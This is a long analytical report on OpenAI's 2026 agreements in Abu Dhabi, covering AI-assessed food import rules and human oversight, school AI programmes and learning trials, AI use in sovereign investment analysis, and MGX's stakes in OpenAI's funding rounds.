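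Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. Abu Dhabi's officials have an advantage over the Polish clerks because their assessments link to individual clauses, and "42 per cent, clause 4" is much easier to check than an unexplained score. But an official with 200 assessments to approve in a day will not open every link. The department could add a few deliberately wrong assessments to the queue each week and count how many the officials catch.

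### Mistranslation, appeals and responsibility

Consistency is the strongest argument for the system after speed. Two importers with identical biscuits should get the same answer, whichever official handles their applications. But if a rule is mistranslated, the system will repeat the error in every case.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which from 2015 tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits, used software that did its arithmetic correctly but applied a different rule from the one in the law. The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, while the software divided the person's income for the year by 26. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year of work and then claimed benefits for the other half appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those with no income. The software calculated a debt that the person did not owe. The government eventually cancelled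 or repaid more than A$1.7 billion, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

The effects of a mistranslation are easier to trace than those of an official's misreading. Once someone finds the error, the government can correct the coded rule, rerun every past application and identify everyone affected, provided it has kept each version of its coded rules and the facts it used in every case. No one could reliably identify everyone affected by an official who had misunderstood the rule for years.

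Importers' appeals can help the authority find rules that are too strict, because a company whose biscuits it wrongly rejects has every reason to complain. A company whose biscuits it wrongly admits will stay silent, and may never know about the mistake. Only random inspections of approved shipments would therefore uncover rules that are too lenient, which are the more dangerous kind in food safety.

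To appeal effectively, the importer needs to see the clause, the facts and the calculation. The government has promised that each assessment will be traceable, but not that applicants will see it. It has described no separate appeal procedure, though the ordinary routes for challenging a decision presumably still apply. The coded rules also need a clear legal status. If the code differs from the text of the law, the text should take precedence, as Barraclough and colleagues argued for New Zealand. Abu Dhabi has not said publicly whether it will.

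The rights of individuals will matter more if the system expands to personal licences. The UAE's data protection law of 2021 lets people object to some automated decisions, but it exempts government bodies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By that reasoning, a decision could still count as automated even if an official clicks to approve it. The ruling does not apply in Abu Dhabi, but it is a good test of whether officials there are really making the decisions.

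Officials remain accountable for final decisions, which is clear but not entirely fair. An official can reasonably answer for approving biscuits with 42 per cent of their shelf life left if the screen showed that number, but not for a clause that the translators left out, because nothing on the screen would reveal the omission. The department that governs the system should answer for the translation, and OpenAI and Inception42 for faults in what they supply. No public document divides the responsibility this way.

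### The "world's first" claim

The official text calls the project "the world's first AI-native Machine-Readable Government initiative". Abu Dhabi chose that name, so the claim is hard to dispute if read literally, but the project's components are older. New South Wales published a coded version of its regulation on charity lotteries and similar games in 2020, and in the early 2000s Singapore built software that checked digital building plans against parts of its building rules. By 2021, the programming language Catala linked each piece of code to its legal source.

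Abu Dhabi may be the first government to combine the use of a large language model on real applications with a link from each finding to a clause and a plan to extend the system to many departments. No earlier project on that scale is well known, but no one keeps a register of such systems, and a food authority elsewhere could be doing the same without announcing it. Abu Dhabi has yet to carry out the planned expansion. Free Press Journal pointed out that the announcement did not specify how many other services would follow, and in early December 2026 the food authority was still the only confirmed user.

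## The five-year agreement for government, business and schools

The five-year agreement between OpenAI and Inception42 is far broader than Machine-Readable Government. According to WAM's report in Gulf News, the two companies will support the use of AI in government, business and education, and will build products together for large UAE organisations, using OpenAI's models and engineers and Inception42's applied AI and consulting.

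The ADNOC deal may also fall under this agreement. Ashish Koshy, Inception42's chief executive, told CNN Business Arabic the day after the signings that the work at ADNOC was part of the wider five-year partnership. He expected the two companies to add more sectors "step by step". WAM listed the agreements separately, so it is unclear whether ADNOC's terms depend on this one.

Suppose a hospital group wants to answer insurers' questions faster. Inception42's consultants might study how staff do the work now and choose which steps to automate. Its developers would connect the group's records to an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's engineers would help where the model performed badly. Inception42 would then train the staff and maintain the system. OpenAI has its own subsidiary for this kind of work, but Inception42 already has contracts with the Abu Dhabi government and knows the local rules.

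The companies have not published a price, a target or an expected number of users. Without a target, they could call almost any growth a success, especially in the UAE, where 70.1 per cent of working-age people already use AI, Gulf News reported. They have also not said whether the agreement is exclusive. That matters most to other software companies there, which might want the same help from OpenAI's engineers.

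### Inception42's products and other partners

In 2023 G42 merged Inception, as the company was then called, with its cloud business and the IT firm Injazat to form Core42. Inception later operated as a separate subsidiary again. Its first commercial product was a procurement system. G42, which was both Inception's owner and the system's first customer, said the system cut the time needed to find suppliers and agree contracts by 40 per cent and reduced costs by 7 to 10 per cent, Middle East AI News reported.

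The range has since grown to include products for health care, energy and climate work, and a suite for government. Inception put seven products on Microsoft's online marketplace in September 2025, according to *Abu Dhabi's Inception releases Agentic AI products for Microsoft* (Shyam, 2025).

Inception's product business already depended partly on OpenAI before the November agreement, which adds OpenAI's engineers and a five-year commitment. In May 2026, Inception launched InceptionClaw, an assistant that ran on GPT-5 models and could carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The company told Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that all data stayed under UAE jurisdiction. Inception's executives got the assistant first, and G42 invited companies and government bodies to apply for early access.

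Inception42 has alternatives, too. In July it launched its own Arabic model for businesses, called Siraj (also the name of Jordan's AI assistant for schools), Al Bayan reported. That month it was also working with Microsoft to give customers a wider choice of agents while processing their data in the UAE, according to Aletihad. It has made smaller deals with NXT Holding, for consulting and training, and with the services group Solutions+, according to CairoScene's *Inception42 & NXT Holding Partner on Enterprise AI in the UAE* and Disrupts' *Solutions+ and Inception42 partner to scale agentic AI in the UAE* (2026).

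Inception42's most ambitious work is for the federal government. It plans to install agents across federal bodies and automate half of government operations within two years, according to Circuit.news' *Abu Dhabi’s Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government*. The project is part of a wider collaboration between G42 and Microsoft, so work under OpenAI's agreement will take place alongside it in some of the same offices.

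The meaning of "half" depends on how the government counts operations. An office might handle 90 licence renewals that take five minutes each and ten disputes that take three hours each. If agents took over 50 of the renewals, the office would have automated half of its cases but saved only 11 per cent of its staff's time.

Like the consulting firms that have invested in OpenAI's Deployment Company, Inception42 stands to gain from recommending AI, even when a simpler form or ordinary software would solve the problem more cheaply. Ministries could reduce the risk of buying AI they don't need by having someone else choose the projects and measure the results, though they would lose some of the convenience of dealing with one company.

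### AI in UAE schools before the agreement

Government schools in the UAE began teaching AI as a subject in the 2025–26 school year, from kindergarten to the final grade. In September 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, announced an AI curriculum for every school in the country, according to Paul's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). Rasheed (2026) reported in *UAE approves school curriculum changes for 2026-27* that the education ministry had merged AI with technology courses for the 2026–27 school year.

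The curriculum mainly teaches children about AI, rather than having them use chatbots to learn subjects such as mathematics. Teachers use play, discussion and critical thinking to avoid making children more reliant on devices. The government also plans to train 22,000 teachers and other educators to use AI in teaching, assessment and lesson planning, according to Abigael and Grassi's *More AI and less screen time* (2026). The education minister, Sarah Al Amiri, presented AI literacy and less screen use as parts of the same policy in Tes' *Why the UAE is rolling out an AI literacy curriculum* (2026). If the OpenAI agreement gives every pupil a chatbot, it could make reducing screen use harder.

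Abu Dhabi's education department supports AI teaching at more than 170 private schools, starting in kindergarten, according to Emarat Al Youm's *التعليم والمعرفة" تعزز تعليم الذكاء الاصطناعي في 170 مدرسة خاصة* (2026). Some private schools elsewhere in the country already use chatbots in class. *4 منصات ذكاء اصطناعي للتعلّم والتدريس في مدارس خاصة* (Ibrahim, 2026) quotes head teachers at schools that follow the ministry's curriculum as saying they had adopted ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, within approved controls.

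The UAE was also one of the eight initial participants in Education for Countries, an earlier programme that OpenAI (2026) launched in January. The programme offers ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities, along with teacher training and research into how AI affects learning. University students in the programme could already use ChatGPT Edu, but in high schools OpenAI planned to start with small pilots. A progress report that OpenAI (2026) published in May gave figures for several countries but none for the UAE.

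The November agreement's contribution to education is therefore hard to identify. UAE pupils did not need it to study AI or use ChatGPT, and neither company has named a school or university that it covers. The most likely benefit is practical help from Inception42, which could connect OpenAI's models to schools' existing software, adapt the models to the Arabic curriculum and train teachers. Each of these would be difficult for a single school to arrange.

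### Rules on pupils' age and data

OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT and requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission. A federal law on children's digital safety, in force since January 2026, generally requires platforms to get a parent's verifiable consent before processing the personal data of a child under 13. The Cabinet can exempt platforms used for education, so this requirement may not apply to a school chatbot.

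Schools must also follow their local regulator. *Dubai schools to receive new rules on AI use for children* (Abigael, 2026) reports that KHDA, Dubai's education authority, is drafting guidelines on when children should begin using technology, and that schools should receive new rules on AI in 2027. An agreement between two companies does not override these authorities, so OpenAI and Inception42 might need separate approval for state schools, private schools in Abu Dhabi and private schools in Dubai.

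Running the model in the UAE would control where pupils' questions are sent, but not who at the school may read them or how long they are kept. A 14-year-old who asks for help with an essay about her family may tell the chatbot things she would not tell a teacher. The companies have not published their terms for handling pupils' data.

Greece has more detailed rules. Its 2026 framework for secondary schools makes participation voluntary and requires a privacy assessment before a school starts using AI. It also bans profiling pupils and making fully automated decisions about their marks, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean review of an education report that OpenAI published in November.

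### Estonia's first year

Estonia is the best comparison because it has published far more evidence than the other countries. In early 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT Edu to Estonian schools through a national programme, AI Leap. By May 2026 the product had reached more than 20,000 pupils and 4,600 teachers. Vocational schools were due to join in the programme's second year, according to *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht.

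Pupils were already using AI before the programme began. According to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), 90 per cent of upper secondary pupils in a survey in early 2024 had used it for learning, while ten months later 47 per cent of teachers had never used it at work. By spring 2026, 95 per cent of the nearly 800 teachers surveyed by AI Leap had used it. Most of them used ChatGPT, and a third also used Gemini. Teachers who took part in the programme were probably keener on AI than the average teacher, so the change among all teachers may have been smaller.

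Use varied among schools with access. One interviewer visited five upper secondary schools between February and April and spoke to 22 pupils and 11 teachers. At some schools, people did not even know how to create an account or change a password, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026).

Estonia also piloted a version of ChatGPT that asks pupils questions (Fàbregas Gomis, 2026, *Un ChatGPT que fa preguntes*). The aim is to make them think instead of copying an answer. But the programme's learning app for pupils, ITI, averaged only 3.07 out of 5 from 182 raters, and the share who would discourage others from using it was 27.5 percentage points larger than the share who would recommend it. A low rating does not prove that the app teaches badly, because pupils may dislike a tool that makes them do the work.

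Estonia still has no published results on learning, which OpenAI, the University of Tartu and Stanford University are studying among more than 20,000 pupils. The University of Tartu's ethics centre has also done an independent risk analysis, and AI Leap has published a summary.

Copying the Estonian model would not be easy. In the Education Technology Society podcast episode *Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?*, Emanuele Bardone, a researcher at the University of Tartu, explained why other countries might struggle to do it. One difficulty for the UAE is that it has many private schools that teach different countries' curricula, whereas Estonia's schools mostly share one.

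Figures from other countries measure use more than benefit. In Kazakhstan, 44,000 educators sent 1.5 million requests to ChatGPT Edu in the first month, or about one a day each. Slovak university staff estimated that they saved around five hours a week, compared with 1.8 hours for the Estonian teachers who gave an estimate.

A randomised trial of 259 science teachers at 68 secondary schools in England produced a smaller figure. Teachers given ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent 31 per cent less time planning lessons and resources, a saving of about 25 minutes a week. Careers News' *Generative AI and Schools requirements* repeated the percentage. The trial covered only planning for two year groups, so teachers might save more across all their work. Unlike the surveys, however, it compared ChatGPT users with colleagues who did not use AI.

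### What trials have found about learning

The clearest warning comes from an experiment in Turkish secondary schools, reported in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a tutor built on the same model, and some without AI. The tutor was instructed to give hints from teachers and withhold the answer. Compared with pupils who had no AI, both chatbot groups solved many more practice problems, but the group with the ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam taken without it.

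Three other trials had better results. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) tested after-school English sessions in Nigeria. *AI Tutoring Can Safely and Effectively Support Students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the British education company Eedi, tested a supervised AI tutor. In *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang and colleagues, 2024), human tutors received suggestions from AI and decided what to tell the pupil.

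| Trial | Participants and random assignment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 Turkish pupils; classes got an ordinary chatbot, a tutor that gave hints, or no AI | Exam scores 17% lower with the ordinary chatbot than with no AI; about the same with the tutor |
| De Simone and colleagues | First-year senior secondary pupils in Nigeria; some got six weeks of sessions with a chatbot and a teacher | English scores 0.23 standard deviations higher |
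| LearnLM and Eedi | 165 pupils at five British schools; help came from a human tutor or from AI whose messages a human checked | 66.2% solved the first problem on the next topic after help from AI, and 60.7% after help from a human |
| Wang and colleagues | About 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils in the United States; some tutors got AI suggestions | Pupils 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic |

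The Nigerian gain would move a pupil from the middle of a group to ahead of about 59 per cent of it. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from more teaching time. The British trial was small, and the companies behind the product ran it. Its human tutors approved about three quarters of the AI's messages with little or no change, but thought the rest needed more work. In the American trial, pupils with the weakest tutors gained most, about 9 percentage points, so AI may be especially useful where good tutors are scarce.

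These trials suggest that the design of a tool and the presence of a teacher matter more than access to a powerful model. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026), a review of recent research, similarly concludes that pupils who hand tasks over to AI without proper guidance produce better work but do not learn more. The trials used much older models than those now available. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should make them better tutors, but they are also better at doing a pupil's homework.

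In the OECD's international PISA tests, pupils who used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science than those who did not. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, warned that this does not show that chatbots caused the difference. Pupils who struggle with science may be more likely to ask for help.

### Should a whole country get the same chatbot?

Supporters of national access argue that pupils already use AI and that schools can at least teach them to use it well. In a 2026 survey of 5,000 pupils in ten European countries, cited in OpenAI's education report, 79 per cent had used AI for homework but only 47 per cent had received guidance on how to do so. Kristina Kallas, Estonia's education minister, said of AI Leap, "We knew that not doing anything, that's the worst option." Ben Jaafar (2026) argued in *The UAE wants to teach schoolchildren how to question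 AI* that AI education for every school was visionary but not guaranteed to succeed.

The same European survey supports guidance more strongly than it supports buying everyone a chatbot. Among pupils without a teacher's guidance, 36 per cent had AI do assignments for them, compared with 18 per cent of those with guidance. Guidance may not explain the whole difference, because conscientious pupils may be more likely to report having had it. Still, guidance costs less than a national licence, and a school can offer it no matter which chatbot its pupils use.

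The case for a national programme is stronger on fairness and privacy. If families have to pay for the best tools, richer children will have an advantage. A government can buy access for everyone and demand stricter data protection than a teenager gets with a personal account. These benefits depend on the contract, and the UAE agreement's terms are not public.

Critics also see a commercial motive. OpenAI's programme combines tools, training, certificates and research, and the consulting firm Serious Insights argued that this embeds the company in national education. A pupil who starts using ChatGPT at 13 will be 18 when a five-year agreement ends, and may keep using it at university and work. Teachers who have built their lessons around one product will also be reluctant to switch.

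Countries have other options. Australia has a partnership with Anthropic, the Netherlands is testing a service of its own, and the Swiss university ETH Zurich has built a teaching assistant, according to Media and Learning's *OECD urges systematic policies as GenAI use in universities becomes near-universal*. The UAE's private schools already use products from four companies. Its state schools could stay free to use other products by storing lessons and pupils' work in formats those products can read.

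The UAE could also find out whether the tools work before committing every school to them. If the companies introduced the tools at 100 randomly chosen schools one year and another 100 the next, researchers could compare the two groups' first-year results on exams taken without AI. OpenAI now recommends that governments arrange independent evaluations that suppliers cannot block, and it accepts that the number of accounts and satisfaction ratings are not evidence of learning. It has not announced such an evaluation for the UAE.

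## Mubadala's agreement and Abu Dhabi's money in OpenAI

Under their agreement, Mubadala, Inception42 and OpenAI will use AI to analyse investments, find new ones and assess risk, according to WAM's report in Gulf News. WAM gave the agreement one sentence and did not explain how the three would divide the work. Going by the other agreements, OpenAI will probably supply the models and Inception42 will install them.

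Mubadala managed about $327 billion at the end of 2024 and invested roughly $32 billion that year. It buys large stakes in private companies as well as listed shares, property and debt. Raising its annual return by a tenth of a percentage point would earn about $327 million more, so the software could pay for itself by improving a few decisions. Mubadala would struggle to prove that the software had raised returns, because they vary by much more than that from year to year for other reasons.

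There is little public information about Mubadala's earlier use of AI, though OpenAI named it as a user in November 2025, a year before the agreement. Mubadala is better known for investing in AI companies than for using their products. *Mubadala ties up with US firm Together AI for UAE investment opportunities* (Khan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 it began looking for AI investments in the UAE with Together AI, a San Francisco company that was also setting up an office in Abu Dhabi. Another Abu Dhabi investor, International Holding Company, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, gave AI a more formal role in 2024 when it made an AI system called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer on its board.

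### An investment case from documents to committee

Suppose Mubadala is considering an invented company that runs refrigerated warehouses. The case would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Search.** Analysts look through hundreds of companies and pick this one to study.
2. **Documents.** The seller opens an online "data room" with thousands of files, including accounts, contracts and permits.
3. **Valuation.** Analysts estimate the company's future profit and work out a fair price.
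4. **Risks.** They list what could go wrong and estimate the cost of each problem.
5. **Committee.** They write a long memo recommending a price. Senior managers question them and decide whether to buy.

A model could help most with the documents. Suppose one customer brings in 30 per cent of the company's revenue and may cancel its contract if the company changes owner, under a clause on page 61 of one of 400 contracts. Analysts short of time might read only the largest contracts, while a model could search all of them in an afternoon. Anyone can then check the finding on page 61.

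Valuation is riskier because it takes judgement. The company reports an annual operating profit of $100 million, and the seller wants 12 times that, or $1.2 billion. But $15 million of the profit came from an insurance payment after a fire, which the accounts mention only in a footnote. A buyer can expect only the other $85 million to continue, so the company is worth $1.02 billion at the same multiple. A model that copied the $100 million correctly but missed the footnote would lead Mubadala to overpay by $180 million.

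The memo could make such a mistake harder for the committee to spot, because language models write as fluently about figures they have guessed as about figures they have checked. If the same model also prepared the list of risks, it could easily overlook the insurance payment again. Mubadala could reduce that danger by having an analyst estimate the continuing profit before seeing the model's answer.

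The search for companies has a different weakness. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 companies would make good investments, and a model recommends 80 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the others. It would recommend 16 good companies and 98 bad ones, so only about one in seven of the recommended companies would be worth buying. Analysts would still save a lot of work, since they would have 114 companies to study instead of 1,000. But they would never look at any of the four good companies the model rejected unless they also studied a random sample of the rejects.

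Confidentiality could limit all of this. Sellers usually open a data room only to buyers who promise to restrict access to the files, so Mubadala may need a seller's permission before sending those files to an outside company's model.

### Tests of AI on financial analysis

*Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel et al., 2025) tested leading models on 980 questions from mock exams for chartered financial analysts, a qualification that many investment staff hold. The best models scored far above a typical pass mark.

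Research on real companies is harder. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) is by Bigeard and colleagues, who developed its 537 questions with experts from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms. To find the answers, a model has to search the web and American companies' official filings. OpenAI's o3 did best in the original test but got more than half of the questions wrong. OpenAI has also tested its models on building the kind of spreadsheets it would expect from a junior investment banker.

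| Test | Task | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| CFA mock exams | Exam questions with all the necessary information | Gemini 3.0 Pro 97.6% at the first level; GPT-5 94.3% at the second |
| *Finance Agent Benchmark* | Research questions that require finding and combining documents | o3 46.8% in 2025; Claude Opus 4.6 60.7% in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's internal test | Financial spreadsheets | GPT-5.2 68.4%; GPT-5.4 87.3% |

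The gap between the first two tests fits the results for professional work in general, where models do much better when someone gives them the right files. Scores are rising fast, and models released later in 2026 would very likely beat all of these. But a data room is harder than either test in one respect, because the seller chooses what goes into it and may leave out the most important document.

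A model can also analyse a company well and still choose investments badly. Earlier studies of trading strategies based on language models had reported impressive profits, usually over short periods and with few shares. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li et al., 2025) tested such strategies over two decades and more than 100 shares, and found that most of the advantage disappeared. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose and took too much risk when markets fell.

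Tests on past data can also mislead, because a model that seems to predict the market of 2019 may be recalling it. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) showed that models can recall the actual values of economic statistics and share indices from before the end of their training data. Mubadala can't judge a model fairly by giving it the documents from an old deal, because the model's training data may include what happened to the company. Instead, it would have to record the model's advice on new deals and wait, often for five years or more, to see how they turned out.

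Models can also have preferences of their own. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee et al., 2025) tested models with conflicting evidence about listed companies. Most of the models favoured large companies, and many stuck to their first judgement after seeing evidence against it. Sticking to a first judgement in this way would be a serious fault in an investment committee, which meets to find out whether that judgement was wrong.

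### What Norway's fund has reported

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund of about $2 trillion, has published some results from its use of AI. Its staff use Claude, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to search the fund's data, study companies' results and follow news about some 9,000 companies. In 2025 the fund estimated that Claude had raised productivity by about 20 per cent, equivalent to 213,000 hours.

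Across roughly 700 employees, that is about 300 hours each, close to a fifth of a working year. The fund probably calculated the hours by multiplying the percentage by its number of staff, so the two figures are one estimate. Neither measures what employees did with the extra time.

Nicolai Tangen, the fund's chief executive, also said in 2025 that AI was saving about $100 million a year in trading costs and could eventually save $400 million. The software cuts these costs by choosing when and how to trade. The current saving is about 0.005 per cent of the fund's value.

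These results concern costs and working time, not the choice of investments. Norway's fund mostly follows stock market indices and owns small stakes in thousands of companies, so it gains a lot from monitoring news and trading cheaply. Mubadala makes fewer, larger purchases, many of them in companies with no public share price. It might save similar time on reading and writing, but savings on trading would matter less, and Norway's results are little evidence of whether AI would help Mubadala choose better companies.

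### MGX's stake in OpenAI

Mubadala is also connected to OpenAI through MGX, an investment company that it helped found and that owns shares in OpenAI. MGX first invested in October 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. A year later, MGX was among the investors who bought $6.6 billion of shares from OpenAI employees at a valuation of $500 billion, according to circuit.news' *OpenAI surges to $500 billion valuation in share sale* (2025). That money went to the employees rather than to OpenAI.

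In January 2026 Altman visited the Middle East and spoke to some of Abu Dhabi's leading state-backed funds about a much larger round of at least $50 billion, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round* (2026). By late March OpenAI had secured more than $110 billion, and MGX was one of five firms leading a further $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). When the round closed on 31 March, OpenAI (2026) reported total commitments of $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion and named MGX among the co-leaders.

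Neither company has published the size of MGX's stake. To estimate it, an outsider would need to know both how much MGX paid and when it bought, because a billion dollars bought about 0.6 per cent of OpenAI at October 2024's price but only 0.08 per cent at November 2026's. MGX has done well on paper. OpenAI's valuation grew by a factor of 2.5 between the employee share sale and November 2026. Some of that growth came from the new money OpenAI received in March, so a share bought in the employee sale would have risen to roughly 2.1 times its purchase price.

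Some of the money MGX invests comes from outside Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 MGX finished raising nearly $50 billion, which it had already begun investing in OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI, chips and data centres, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026). The investors included other sovereign funds in the region, pension funds and large institutions, according to *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资* (卜), a report on a Chinese financial news site that cites Bloomberg. MGX planned to invest up to $10 billion a year, so putting $3 billion into one OpenAI round would use 30% of the annual maximum.

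### The autumn 2026 funding round

By September, OpenAI was looking for money again. It needed a lot because in July it had commitments of more than $665 billion for chips and data centres. Its revenue at the end of the third quarter was running at about $50 billion a year. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) took both figures from earlier press reports. The commitments extend over several years, but they would equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

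On 5 October, *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from MGX, other UAE funds and BlackRock at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Two investors later told Reuters that OpenAI had first asked for $1.5 trillion. Some investors objected to the price, and on 22 October *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI was offering shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That was about 11 per cent below the $1.4 trillion sought in September but 47 per cent above the March valuation.

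The reduction is weak evidence that the UAE investors bargained hard, because investors were becoming less enthusiastic about AI companies in general, and many others may also have pushed for a lower price. Some investors had cut their estimate of Anthropic's future stock market value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

OpenAI described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing. In June it had filed confidential papers for a listing, and in August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would be a public company in 2027. Altman was more cautious in September, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public". Private investment would let OpenAI wait for a better time to list.

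On 22 October OpenAI asked investors to sign by 30 October. UAE investors and Coatue, an American investment firm, were expected to lead the round. By 31 October OpenAI had secured $11 billion and had lowered its goal to $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026). It was also considering an offer to wealthy individuals to make up some of the difference.

Altman was in Abu Dhabi two days later to sign the four agreements. The day after the signing, Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region were still discussing a round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The first $11 billion had reached OpenAI's accounts by Friday 6 November, and people familiar with the round expected the rest within weeks, according to الاقتصادية's *أوبن إيه آي" تجمع 11 مليار دولار بتقييم 1.25 تريليون دولار*.

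MGX and SoftBank took part in the round, two investors told Reuters (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026). The UAE's share was probably much larger than SoftBank's. 新浪网 reported that a group of UAE investors including MGX had promised billions of dollars and was likely to be the round's largest investor, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing hundreds of millions (*阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*, 2026). None of the investors has published an exact sum.

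OpenAI had raised $15 billion in the round by 12 November, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That figure, still the latest known in early December, is half of what OpenAI originally wanted and three quarters of its reduced goal. OpenAI has not announced that the round is complete. At its September rate of revenue, OpenAI takes in $15 billion in less than four months, so the money can cover only a small part of its data centre bills.

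### Did the investment and the agreements depend on each other?

No published source links any of the four agreements to an investment in OpenAI. The official text does not mention MGX, the funding round or any purchase of shares. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg on the round.

The closest evidence of a link is a report about a different deal. In October, one unnamed person told CNBC that OpenAI was negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE alongside the investment, as Dina reported. If that is right, OpenAI was discussing investment and business at the same time. But the claim comes from a single source, and none of the four agreements covers extra computing capacity for OpenAI, which would more likely involve data centres such as Stargate UAE.

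OpenAI's deadline, the signings and the arrival of the first $11 billion all fell within eight days, which may suggest that the investment and the agreements were linked. Much of the timing has innocent explanations. ADIPEC's dates were fixed long before, the government's work with OpenAI began early in 2026, and MGX had been a shareholder for two years. OpenAI had also secured the $11 billion before the signings. The agreements could still have helped persuade investors who had not yet committed, or the parties could have settled both the investment and the agreements privately in October, but no one has produced evidence of either.

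The overlapping roles are much better documented:

| Body | Connection with OpenAI as an investor | Business with OpenAI | Connection with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Owns shares | Among the first equity funders of OpenAI's Stargate Project in the United States | Mubadala and G42 were its founding partners |
| Mubadala | Backs MGX | Customer under the November agreement | Received shares in G42 in 2020; its chief executive is vice-chairman of MGX |
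| G42 | Backs MGX | Builds and pays for Stargate UAE; sells and installs OpenAI's technology | Its chairman also chairs MGX |
| ADNOC | None known | Customer | Belongs to the same emirate as Mubadala |

Such ties are common in the AI industry. Microsoft and Nvidia both invest in OpenAI and sell it computing, and Microsoft also owns part of G42. But in Abu Dhabi, one government backs most of the investors and customers, so perhaps nobody on the buyer's side has a reason to object.

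Mubadala has ties to the suppliers it chose. Khaldoon Al Mubarak runs Mubadala and helps to oversee MGX, which gains if OpenAI becomes more valuable. Mubadala also owns shares in G42, the parent of Inception42, so it part-owns one of its suppliers. OpenAI's models are among the best available, and G42 is the obvious company to install them in Abu Dhabi, so these ties don't mean that Mubadala chose badly. But it has not published a comparison with other suppliers.

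By a rough calculation, the emirate could not easily make money just by buying from OpenAI. Investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annual revenue. If they kept using that multiple, a contract worth $10 million a year would add $250 million to OpenAI's value. An investor with 1 per cent of the shares would gain $2.5 million on paper, and would need 4 per cent to gain as much as one year's payment under the contract. The agreements could do more for OpenAI's valuation as publicity, by showing investors that a government and a large oil company were willing to rely on its products.

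MGX's outside investors have more reason to worry. A pension fund that invested with MGX wants the highest return for the risk. Abu Dhabi's government might pay more for OpenAI's shares if it also got data centres, early access to models or goodwill in Washington, and the pension fund would bear part of the extra cost without getting those benefits. Nobody has shown that MGX overpaid. It bought at the same reported valuation as SoftBank, which is slight evidence that it didn't, although SoftBank, as a partner in Stargate, has its own business reasons to support OpenAI.

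MGX also owns shares in OpenAI's competitors. It co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 and has invested in xAI, so it has less reason to favour OpenAI than an investor whose only AI holding was OpenAI. But Mubadala may want advice on whether to put more money into Anthropic or xAI, and it would be getting that advice from a rival's model. Researchers could check for bias by giving the model the same accounts with the companies' names changed. Mubadala might also hesitate to show OpenAI's systems a competitor's confidential plans, even though OpenAI does not train its models on business customers' data by default.

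The conflict also affects OpenAI's decisions. Its rules allow it to restrict or withdraw its service if a customer misuses the models. OpenAI would risk losing investment by enforcing those rules against an Abu Dhabi government body if that government's funds were the largest investors in its latest round and might be needed for the next one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument about his own company in a memo to staff that WIRED published in July 2025. He warned that the hope of future investment would give Gulf states some "soft power" over Anthropic. He concluded that it should seek their money anyway because rivals would have it, and Anthropic accepted investment from MGX seven months later.

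MGX has limited formal power over OpenAI, since the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board and OpenAI has not announced a seat for MGX. One director, Adebayo Ogunlesi, does have business ties to MGX. He joined the board in January 2025 and runs Global Infrastructure Partners, the BlackRock company that is MGX's partner in its data centre fund. These ties give MGX no vote at OpenAI, but directors should disclose them when they discuss deals with Abu Dhabi.

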